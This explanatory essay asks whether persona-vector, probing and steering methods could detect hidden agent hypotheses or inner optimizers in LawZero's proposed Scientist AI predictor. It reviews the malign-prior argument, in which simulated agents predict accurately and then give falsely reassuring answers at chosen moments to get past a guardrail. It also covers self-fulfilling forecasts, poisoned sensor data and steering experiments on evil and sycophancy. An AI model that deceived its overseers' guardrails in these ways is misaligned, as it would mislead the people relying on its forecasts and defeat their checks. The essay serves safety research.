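# Detecting a concealed agent hypothesis in a learned world model

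## The two systems and the question asked of them

Large language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and in doing so they learn to write in character. One network can write as a patient tutor, a flatterer or a villain. Researchers have found that some of these characters correspond to measurable patterns in the network's internal activity, so they can look for a character there as well as in the text.

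LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is developing a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. Given a statement about the world, it should return the probability that the statement is true, without playing a character or holding a conversation. It would draw on many competing theories of how the data came about. Some of these will be agent hypotheses, which are theories that a goal-directed actor produced or shaped the data. For example, a run of odd bank transfers might come from a software fault or from a thief, and "there is a thief" is an agent hypothesis. The hypothesis is concealed if the thief steals only where nobody checks, so that every transfer the auditors examine looks ordinary. It then fits the audited records exactly as well as the hypothesis that there is no thief.

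Could the methods that find characters in language models also find an agent hypothesis, open or concealed, in a system like LawZero's? The answer depends largely on how the two systems work.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each position in the text from the lists it receives for that position and earlier ones. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

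These are probabilities about text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* bases its contrast between the two systems on this point. After the words "The Moon is made of", a good language model should give "cheese" a substantial probability because people do write that, whatever the Moon is actually made of.

Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate what people have written. Bengio adds that people wrote this text in pursuit of their own goals, so the patterns the network reproduces carry those goals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers adjust the network by trial and error so that behaviour with a good score becomes more likely. The score may come from a checkable answer, a completed task or the approval of human raters. A persona is a character that the model plays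 when it produces text, such as the polite Assistant that developers deliberately train for a chat product.

To look for a persona from the inside, think of an activation with *d* numbers as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector *v* in that space, and the projection of an activation *a* onto it is

(a · v) / ‖v‖

The projection of an activation onto *v* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the length of *v*. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0 and (−1, 0.5) has a projection of −0.2. If the projection tends to be high on flattering text and low on plain text, researchers take it as the strength of flattery. To find such a *v*, they need a contrast set, which consists of pairs of inputs that differ in whether the property is present. A persona vector, for example, comes from activations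 when a character trait is shown and when it is absent.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Usually it has the form

p = σ(w · a + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training picks the weights *w* and the offset *b* that best separate the labelled examples. (The weights are then a direction themselves.)

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. The training data in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) pair "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia", labelled honest, with "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa", labelled deceptive. The true sentence is also the likelier one, so a probe could get these pairs right by tracking likelihood alone. The data therefore also include questions about the symbols of chemical elements, with an instruction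 to give the wrong answer. The correct answer is still labelled honest even though it disobeys the instruction, so a probe that tracks obedience will fail. But "deceptive" here means only that the sentence is false. A model can produce a false sentence without aiming to mislead anyone, and a probe trained on these labels can't distinguish that from an attempt to deceive.

Steering changes the activations instead of only reading them. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs, or subtract the part of each activation that lies along it, and see whether the output changes. They do this because a probe might find information that the network carries but never uses, and removing that information would not change the output. If adding a "flattery" direction makes the replies more flattering, there is some reason to think that the direction plays a part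 in producing them.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading AI companies want to build. It described, without equations, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, mid-2026) added the mathematics and organised the design around a neural network called the Predictor and a helper called the Explainer. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), uses the names "estimator" and "generator" instead.

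The Predictor takes a query (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a context and *y* is a statement, and returns Q(*y* | *x*), a number between 0 and 1. In LawZero's example, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05. The statement must be true or false, so "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualifies but "Hello!" does not.

What Q should match is a posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior, P₀, which is a set of probabilities that one holds before any data come in. LawZero's prior covers causal models, programs that spell out how each variable depends on others, and it might for instance favour programs with short descriptions. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each causal model W by the probability that W gives to the dataset Dₙ, a fixed collection of *n* records:

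P₀(W | Dₙ) ∝ P₀(W) · P₀(Dₙ | W)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". So a theory gains weight when it makes the actual data more probable than its rivals do. The updated probabilities are the posterior, Pₙ, and the right answer to a query is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Nobody can compute this exactly for a model of the whole world, so LawZero wants a network that approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in a narrow sense. Its answers can be wrong, but they depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, and not on what will happen once somebody hears them.

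LawZero first prepares the data, in a step it calls contextualization, because most text mixes fact, opinion, error and salesmanship. It writes direct measurements, the results of executed computations and proven statements in a "factual" syntax. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, which states that source S said X and gives the place and date. "X is true" is a separate statement, and the Predictor estimates its probability.

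Training could also give a Predictor a reason to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the result. He can easily be right by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game. A Predictor might do something similar if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true in the world. The consequence-invariance requirement is meant to prevent this. Under it, nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. The measure of error reaches zero only when Q equals the posterior for the fixed dataset. Engineers may not choose between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts did after release, but they can add the outcomes to a larger dataset for the next training run, as ordinary records.

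The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and its training has to include questions about what would follow from releasing a given answer. The code around it, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, uses these forecasts as a guardrail. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, the guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and the user gets no prediction.

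LawZero's argument that training will seldom produce a dangerous Predictor relies on consequence-invariance, but this requirement restricts only what training may reward. The network can still represent agents, and Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor to model people's planning and deception, because it must do so to forecast what people do.

### One claim, from web page to probability

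In 2025 the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². Bengio and colleagues use this claim as their example. If the ground were accelerating upward at that rate, a dropped stone would appear to fall just as it does now, so someone who only ever dropped stones in one garden could not tell this theory from ordinary gravity.

Contextualization would store the sentence as a communication act, recording that this claim appeared in this FAQ in 2025. That record would be true even if the claim about the Earth were false.

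During training, the Predictor has to account for the record. The Explainer helps by proposing latent statements, which nobody has observed to be true or false but which might explain what people did observe. For a communication act, the Explainer must include the claim itself, here that the Earth is accelerating upward, as a possible fact. It may add other statements, for instance that members of the society distrust space agencies. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities by how well the statements help to explain the data.

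To illustrate how that should go with invented numbers, suppose the claim starts with odds of 1 to 99. The FAQ entry is perhaps twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 2 to 99. Gravity surveys find that gravity is stronger at the poles than at the equator, which is hard to explain if the Earth accelerates evenly. If that evidence counts against the claim by a factor of a thousand, the odds fall to 2 to 99,000, a probability of about 0.00002.

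Another thousand web pages making the same claim would barely support it, because people passing the belief to one another would explain those pages whether or not the Earth is accelerating. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to write that the Earth is flat, unless its developers corrected it afterwards, while a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who write such things.

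A user of the finished system could then ask two separate questions. Did the society make the claim? The probability should be near 1. Is the Earth accelerating upward? Near 0. The Predictor can give these answers directly, from a single pass through the network, or it can take the slow route. There the Explainer proposes several sets of latent statements, the Predictor samples truth values for each set, and the system averages the answers that result:

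Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) · [Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K)]

Here each *z* is a set of latent statements and their truth values. The user can also see the statements, which form a readable trace of the explanation.

### The two questions, and what exists so far

Persona detection methods can be applied to the Predictor mechanically, since it is a neural network and researchers can project its activations, train probes on them and steer them. But the Predictor doesn't play a character. Researchers compute a persona vector by recording activations while a language model acts out a trait, whereas the Predictor might give the thief a probability of 3 percent without producing a single word that a thief would say. It also wouldn't inherit persona directions from a language model, because Bengio and colleagues do not start it from a pretrained one. They do argue that a good Predictor keeps enough information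 to reconstruct next-word probabilities, because one could ask it how probable each next word is after any beginning of a text. If they are right, the network must contain a great deal of information about how villains and flatterers write, though not necessarily as a direction.

Concealment may not erase the signature. A direction comes from a contrast, and a careful thief leaves no contrast in the audited records. But the theories with and without the thief must differ somewhere, or nothing would be missing from the bank. A network that learns to answer questions about the unaudited accounts under each theory must therefore represent some difference between them. It is much less clear how large that difference is, or whether anyone could find it without already knowing where to look.

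LawZero has published mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm. They also leave several premises for future builders to test, including the premise that the factual syntax keeps its meaning in subjects where almost all the data are communication acts. They suggest experiments on a pretrained language model fine-tuned with their objective. Such a model would be a natural place to look for persona directions that survived the fine-tuning. Fornasiere and colleagues report that work on the system is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

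In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. LawZero does not plan to demonstrate its first working products until 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*

Nobody seems to have published a search for personas, or for agent hypotheses, in a trained Predictor. The nearest experiment on LawZero's *Research* page used ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some activations at a chosen sentence, or added random noise to them, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. This shows how well a language model detects interference with its own activations, but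 not what a Predictor's activations would look like when one of its theories contains a thief. For now, evidence on that has to come from theory, small predictors that researchers can take apart, and language models.

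## Three things that an agent hypothesis can mean

People use similar names for at least three different objects, and a detector that finds one may be useless on the others. One kind of agent that a world model might contain is a clerk who steals from unaudited accounts. This is probably the least worrying kind, and people who worry about agents inside predictors often mean something stranger.

A *described agent* is part of the world that the model describes. When the Predictor gives a probability of 3 percent to "a clerk is stealing", the clerk is part of that world, just as the vault and the weather are. Many rival theories can include a thieving clerk, and if there really is one, the true theory includes him too.

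A *strategic theory* explains all of the Predictor's data, from ledgers to gravity surveys, through one actor who selected it to match what an honest theory predicts. The two theories give different answers to some question the actor cares about, such as whether a certain payment is safe.

An *inner optimizer* is a goal-directed process, not a theory, and the network's own weights carry it out. A network with one might answer the payment question falsely because the false answer advances the optimizer's goal, even if every theory with non-negligible probability supports the true answer.

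If a computer with unlimited power calculated the posterior exactly, without a neural network, there would be no inner optimizer, because there would be no weights to implement it. The strategic theory would remain, with whatever probability the prior and the data give it. The thief would also remain, as he should. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction in their 2026 paper. They say the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, whereas a malicious process in the weights would be a deviation of the network from the posterior.

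Training reduces the distance between the network and the posterior, which helps against an inner optimizer that gives false answers but not against a strategic theory that the posterior itself favours. A network that copied this posterior perfectly would have zero error and still get the payment wrong. Bengio and colleagues mention this case alongside inner optimizers and ordinary errors, and argue that in all three, serious harm would require a rare, coordinated pattern of deviations from the posterior. But a posterior that favours a strategic theory could lead to serious harm without any such deviations. For that case they have to rely on a separate assumption, that a guardrail running on the exact posterior would be safe enough, and on their expectation that such a theory would be visible in the Predictor's explanations.

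### Liars, poisoned data and simulated people

Suppose a finance manager has sent forty emails assuring colleagues that some odd transfers are routine. As with the Flat Earth FAQ, the dataset would record only that he wrote them. One possible cause of the emails is that what he wrote is true, and the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the author's intentions as an example of the other causes that the system should discover. If the ledger doesn't fit the emails, "the manager is lying" becomes more probable. He is a described agent, and a Predictor that identifies him is working correctly. Its activations may well show a strong trace of deception because the emails involve deception, even though its own answer is correct.

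He stays a described agent as long as there are some records he can't tamper with. We can extend the theory by supposing that he also forged the ledger, then that he bribed the auditors, then that he runs the server that holds the dataset. Each step makes the theory longer and leaves fewer records that could count against it. When no record could count against it, the theory has become a strategic one. I don't think there is a sharp border between the two.

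A poisoned data source is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker has tampered for years with the temperature sensors at a chemical plant, so that the plant looks safer than it is. If the dataset records what somebody reported about the temperature, "somebody is falsifying the reports" can compete as an explanation. But LawZero enters direct measurements in its factual syntax, so the Predictor treats the false readings as things that people observed. The attacker exists in the world, but none of the model's theories has to include one. The posterior follows correctly from the data but is wrong about the plant, and the network reproduces it accurately. A search of the activations for agents could correctly find none. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody has curated the observations adversarially, and their theorems don't cover a data-collection process that somebody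 has engineered to make the posterior harmful.

An agent hypothesis can also mean a simulated character who "knows" that she is simulated. A model that predicts people has to predict what they do when they think about their own situation. Some people take seriously the idea that they live in a simulation, and a few act on it, so an accurate model has to predict that behaviour too. If the model simulates one such person in enough detail, she could reason, "If somebody is simulating me, they will read what I write next", and choose her words for that reader.

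Which of the three meanings applies depends on how much her choices affect. If a user asks what she will write and the Predictor assigns a high probability to the strange message, she is a described agent, and the forecast may be right. If, on the leading theory, her choices also determine what the data will show about the payment, she is the actor in a strategic theory. If the computation that works out her choices begins to change answers that are unrelated to her on every theory, the network has an inner optimizer.

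A good world model may not get into this position. It can predict what a character will do from what people like her tend to do, without stepping through her thoughts one by one, just as one can calculate a sine without summing an infinite series. She would also have to exploit a flaw in the model to break out, and a more capable model should have fewer flaws. But she could influence readers without any flaw, because an accurate forecast of a manipulative message exposes them to that message. She has far less opportunity to do this through a Predictor that returns a single number than through a chatbot that prints her words, although people also read the Explainer's statements.

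### What the weight of a theory decides

The Predictor's target is an average over theories, and each theory counts in proportion to its posterior probability, or weight. Take just two of them. The honest theory gives a certain harm a probability of 0.30, and a strategic theory gives it 0.01. If the strategic theory has weight *w*, the answer is

P(harm) = (1 − w) · 0.30 + w · 0.01

This comes to 0.2997 when *w* = 0.001, where the strategic theory has almost no effect on the result, and 0.0103 when *w* = 0.999, where the honest theory has almost no effect.

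If both theories fit the records equally well, their relative weight depends only on the prior. The weights below use a prior that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its description.

| Length of the strategic theory | Its weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the honest theory | 0.001 | 0.2997 |
| 3 bits longer | 0.11 | 0.268 |
| the same length | 0.5 | 0.155 |
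| 3 bits shorter | 0.89 | 0.042 |
| 10 bits shorter | 0.999 | 0.0103 |

Suppose the guardrail blocks anything with more than a 5 percent chance of harm. The strategic theory then needs a weight of about 0.86 before the harmful action gets through. Bengio and colleagues value averaging for this reason. An ordinary learner that faces two equally good explanations may settle on either, and it could settle on the one that predicts no harm. The average at equal weights is 0.155, and the guardrail still blocks. (False alarms are much easier to cause. Swap the two figures, so that the honest theory gives 0.01 and the strategic theory 0.30, and a weight of 0.14 is enough to cross the line.)

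A described agent shifts the answer in the opposite direction from the strategic theory in the table. Adding a thief to the model makes theft more probable. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a posterior dominated by a malicious agent would be conservative, because it would give that agent's harms a high probability and the guardrail would withhold more. Their argument holds for the thief, but I don't think it holds for a strategic theory like the one in the table, where the forecast is "no harm" and people in the real world are harmed by believing it.

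### How a strategic theory might gain weight

Such a theory might be able to reach 0.999. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that something like this might happen under the Solomonoff prior, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length.

The prior in question goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It covers every computer program that could have produced the data. In the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, the probability of a string of bits *x* is

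M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. A program of 20 bits therefore counts for about one millionth. To predict the next bit, one divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). No computer can do this exactly, but it is a standard ideal of prediction, and LawZero's 2025 paper refers to Solomonoff for its own preference for short theories.

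The argument starts from the fact that a program's weight here depends only on its length. A short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years therefore has more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

According to the argument, some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent life evolves. Xu illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In some programming languages the rules take only a few bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another 8 bytes, and a way of reading bits out of the grid another 2. Xu puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range.

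Inhabitants of such a world could discover that their physics is simple and infer that their actions affect the predictions of anybody who uses this prior. The next premise is that some of them might want to exploit this. They would look for places in their world that a short program would probably read as output, and write their message there. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anybody who could move the iron would control that program's predictions.

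Xu explains how a detour through another universe could be shorter than a direct description of ours by comparing it to programming in a version of Python in which every letter must be typed ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to spell out, once, a command that runs ordinary Python, and to write the rest in ordinary Python. The honest theory is also longer because, after the laws of physics, it must specify which spot in the universe the data come from. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why this gives the simulators an opening. Solomonoff's method has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer that somebody uses, so the data could just as well come from the inside of a star. The simulators consider only data that feed important decisions. Xu guesses that this narrows the field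 by a factor of a million to a billion, and by another thousand because few decisions are important, which together saves roughly 30 to 40 bits.

Finally, the simulators predict our data correctly until a decision they care about, and then make false predictions. If every step holds, they determine a good part of the prediction at that moment.

### Is the strategic theory longer?

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues replied directly to Christiano. They argued that a causal model takes longer to describe if it contains an agent with goals, and that 10 extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut the model's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. An elaborate agent would need many more bits.

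Xu had already considered this kind of objection, that a program which predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one which only predicts well. Xu replies that the program doesn't need to contain instructions for turning malign. It can specify a simple world in which agents evolve and work out that strategy for themselves. So LawZero's reply is convincing for an agent added to an otherwise honest theory, but not for one that a short theory produces as a by-product.

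Neither side can show which theory is shorter. In the table, a change from 3 bits longer to 3 bits shorter lowers the answer from 0.268 to 0.042. Xu estimates the size of the simulated world alone at 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, which is too wide a range to settle a difference of six bits.

A related objection is that the inhabitants couldn't reach the right output. They can't observe which part of their world the program reads, and simple ways of reading a world may begin at its first moment, long before anyone evolves. Xu, following Christiano, answers that the honest theory also has to start reading at a late and complicated spot. The theory that contains the simulators only has to be simple compared with other theories that predict equally well.

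### What a bound on total error leaves open

There is a theorem that seems to dispose of the problem. M is a sum that includes the honest theory, so if H(x) is the probability that the honest theory gives to the data and L is its length in bits, then

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) · H(x)

A prediction's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. The inequality means that M's total log loss, over any amount of data, exceeds the honest theory's by at most L bits. Each lie that increases M's loss relative to the honest theory's uses up some of those L bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that the mixture predicts accurately after enough observations from a computable source.

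But the bound limits the total error, not when the errors occur. In the earlier case, the strategic theory has a weight of 0.999 and the honest theory 0.001, so at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, of the allowance remain. If the harm then occurs, the mixture loses 6.6 bits where the honest theory would have lost 1.7. At 4.9 bits of excess loss each, the bound leaves room for a couple of these errors, and for some harms even one is too many. Three such harms would bring the honest theory back to a weight of about 0.96, if somebody recorded them and updated on them.

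Readers of Wyeth's post argued over this. One relied on the bound, which also holds for a version of the method that runs on a finite computer. Another answered that a predictor with its own goals can predict very well on average and choose when to make its few false predictions. This reader offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the bound would rule that out.

So the worry is limited to questions where correction never comes or comes too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a person who will sit in a sealed room for a year and then write down an answer, while people use a predictor to get that answer today. Nobody can check the prediction for a year, and by then people may have acted on it.

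LawZero's design has some of this problem, since the Predictor can't learn from the outcomes of its answers until the next training run. When the guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions using such a prior, doesn't explore enough to correct a bad one, so the bias can last indefinitely. A pure predictor has less of this problem because it receives data whatever it predicts, and a guardrail is somewhere between the two.

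Another gap in the theorem is that it assumes a computable process generates the data. A world in which people act on the answers of an uncomputable predictor is not a computable process, so the guarantee does not hold exactly when the simulators would have something to gain.

### Limits on computation

Uncomputability also limits the simulators. They live inside computable programs, so they can't run the predictor they hope to fool or simulate a world in which somebody else runs it. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) concludes that they could only study a computable substitute. Any substitute that people would use has to return answers in reasonable time. It would therefore favour fast programs, and a program that simulates galaxies to predict one camera is very slow. So the simulators could influence only a prior that nobody uses.

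A commenter on nostalgebraist's post compares such an agent to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals the government uses to decide whom to trust, and can tailor its advice to them, without building a copy of the government and hiring copies of the other nine experts. The commenter grants that a method which used its computing power perfectly would leave no room for such an agent, but says that the algorithms people build seldom do. nostalgebraist was not persuaded, and answered that some idealisations go badly wrong even when what they leave out is very small. For example, the layer of air that clings to an aircraft wing is very thin, but a calculation that omits it gets the forces on the wing wrong.

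One could also penalise slow programs in the prior itself. *Some problems with making induction benign* doubts that this would work, because a program could predict what the other universe's inhabitants would probably do by reasoning in the abstract, without simulating their universe. Such a program may be both short and fast. A reader objected that the program would still have to work out which message the inhabitants had chosen, and it isn't obvious how it could do that with little computation.

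In their 2025 reply, Bengio and colleagues also make an argument about computation. The network that approximates the posterior has limited computing power, so using some of it for a long-term plan makes its predictions less precise elsewhere, which also reduces the theory's weight. This seems right to me for a network of fixed size, but the exact posterior has no such limit. LawZero promises that the network will get closer to the posterior as computing power grows, but the same growth weakens this penalty.

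It is unclear how much of the argument applies to LawZero's prior. Each variable in its causal models has few direct causes, and nobody has shown that a theory containing an entire simulated civilisation would count as short under that prior. But David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument depends little on the Solomonoff prior and that a more general one can replace it. If so, a different prior might not help.

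Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously, but still lists many conditions that must hold. The simulators' universe has to be simple and has to evolve intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power, must care very much about influencing other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who have different goals. The theory also loses weight each time an important moment passes and nobody intervenes, although the simulators might avoid this by starting fresh simulations from the latest untouched state. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

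That seems to me a reasonable guess, but only a guess, because nobody in the dispute has run an experiment. I take from it only that a perfect fit to the records is no evidence against a strategic theory, since the theory was constructed to fit them. Its weight then depends on the prior and on how well a finite network approximates the posterior, and we can't infer either from the Predictor's track record.

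### What a detector would have to find

Described agents are the easiest to detect. Researchers could compute a direction by contrasting records with and without a fraudster. But detecting one would be a poor alarm, because the world is full of agents and a good Predictor represents many of them. The harm here comes from errors about these agents, which can include missing a real thief or assigning far too high a probability to an innocent clerk's guilt.

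For a strategic theory, the detector has to measure how much weight the Predictor gives the theory. The Predictor may well represent the theory at a weight of 0.001, since a user can ask what would follow if it were true. A projection that is high whenever the network represents the theory would be equally high at weights of 0.001 and 0.999, but only the second is dangerous. The harm from a strategic theory is a falsely reassuring answer to a few chosen questions, and the weight limits how wrong that answer can be.

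Looking for disagreement between theories might be more practical than looking for agents. A comment under *Some problems with making induction benign* divides the defence into two tasks: keeping the correct theory's weight from falling too far below those of the malicious theories, and being cautious when the surviving theories disagree. The commenter expects an attacker to delay the disagreement until late, so a long record of good predictions is no defence. If two theories have equal weight and one gives a probability of 0.30 while the other gives 0.01, the disagreement is easy to notice. If one theory has a weight of 0.999 and the other 0.001, someone has to search for the disagreement.

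An inner optimizer has no such limit on its effect. It could push the reported harm down to 0.01 even while the honest theory had all the weight, and it could coordinate such changes across many questions, which Bengio and colleagues regard as the mark of a dangerous Predictor. Detecting it requires finding out how the network computes its answer, not just what it represents, because a network might represent a schemer's plan whether it describes the plan or carries it out. Steering would provide better evidence. If removing a direction changes only the forecasts about the schemer, the direction probably belongs to a description. If it also changes the answers to safety questions that don't involve the schemer, something in the network is using the direction for another purpose.

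## How a persona is found as a direction in a language model

Steering requires a direction, and researchers have a method for finding one for the characters that a language model plays. Most of them build on the version in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). *Persona vectors* tested the method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts, and also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

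### From a description to a vector

The method starts with a trait and a short description of it. For example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes altruistic answers as ones that stress helping others, often to the speaker's disadvantage, without expecting anything in return.

A language model then writes instructions to show the trait, instructions to do the opposite, and questions that should bring out the difference. For evil, one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model under study answers each question under both kinds of instruction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows Anthropic's protocol and combines 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per persona.

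Some of those answers won't fit, because a model with an instruction to be evil may refuse or write nonsense. Another language model therefore acts as a judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The judge has a probability for every number it might print, so researchers can average over all of them instead of taking a single one. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, give the formula as

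score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s)

where *s* runs over the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and p(s) is the judge's probability for *s*. If the judge puts 0.6 on 80, 0.2 on 70 and the remaining 0.2 on declining to score, the answer gets (48 + 14) / 0.8 = 77.5. Su and colleagues discard an answer if the numbers together get less than 0.25.

Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses the same cutoff for an even smaller Llama model.

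The rest is arithmetic. For each remaining answer, researchers record the activations at one layer and average them over the answer's tokens. They average again over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that don't, and subtract:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

In two dimensions, if the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), *v* would be (2, −1).

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so the subject matter mostly cancels out. But as with a probe, anything else that regularly accompanies the trait stays in the direction, such as rudeness in evil answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoids this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. The model writes each answer beforehand, under a neutral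 instruction. The words of the answer are identical in both readings, so any difference in the activations over them must come from the description.

### Reading the direction and adding it

To test the vectors as a monitor, Anthropic wrote system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the "evil" vector was high just before the model began writing an evil answer.

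Sun and Zhang did something similar with Qwen 2.5-7B in six economic games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Instructions to be altruistic raised both the judge's ratings and the projections. Instructions to be selfish gave roughly the same results as no instruction. Either the model was already playing selfishly, or selfishness isn't simply the opposite end of the altruism direction.

These are correlations, and the vector might only register the instruction's description of the trait. Sun and Zhang therefore also steered the model, at a strength set by β:

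a′ = a + β · v

In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at β = 3. The reasons it gave also changed. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and 0.02 times at β = 3. So the direction affects decisions, at least in this model. Steering away from altruism was much less effective, and below β = −2 the model became more generous again. At extreme strengths it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

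The steered model's actions also didn't match its words. In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay a player it has harmed, the judge's altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only half. The mismatch was worse with a vector for forgiveness. In the Trust Game, stronger steering made the model talk more about rebuilding confidence but send less money to the player who had betrayed it. This is less surprising given that a judge had picked the answers used to build the vector by rating what the model wrote.

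A large enough push in any direction might change a model's behaviour, so a convincing steering experiment also needs a random vector of the same length as a control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this control. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did not, so their map of 53 traits in two models describes how the models respond to steering but can't rule out a general effect of disturbing the activations. The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review experiments in which steering worked in a narrow band of central layers and had essentially no effect in late ones. This fits the idea that a persona direction influences later computations, rather than only reflecting words that have already been determined.

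Anthropic also found causal evidence in training. It fine-tuned models on data that would normally make them evil, and added the "evil" vector to their activations during training. When it then removed the vector, these models showed less of the trait than models trained on the same data without the vector. Anthropic's explanation is that the vector already supplies the personality shift that fits the data, so training doesn't have to build that shift into the weights.

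Nobody has fully explained why a vector taken from finished answers also controls future ones. *Persona vectors* suggests that a persona usually lasts for many tokens, so the persona in the text so far will probably continue in the text that follows.

### The Assistant among 275 other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters to find where the Assistant lies among them. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of 5 instructions, for 1,200 answers in total. A judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector.

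They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. Although the activations have thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the role vectors. The first direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was close to the consultants' end.

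Lu and colleagues also computed a direction for this contrast, which they call the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average of the vectors for fully played roles from the average activation of the default Assistant. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 for random directions. The component analysis uses no label for the Assistant, so the axis isn't just an artefact of the subtraction.

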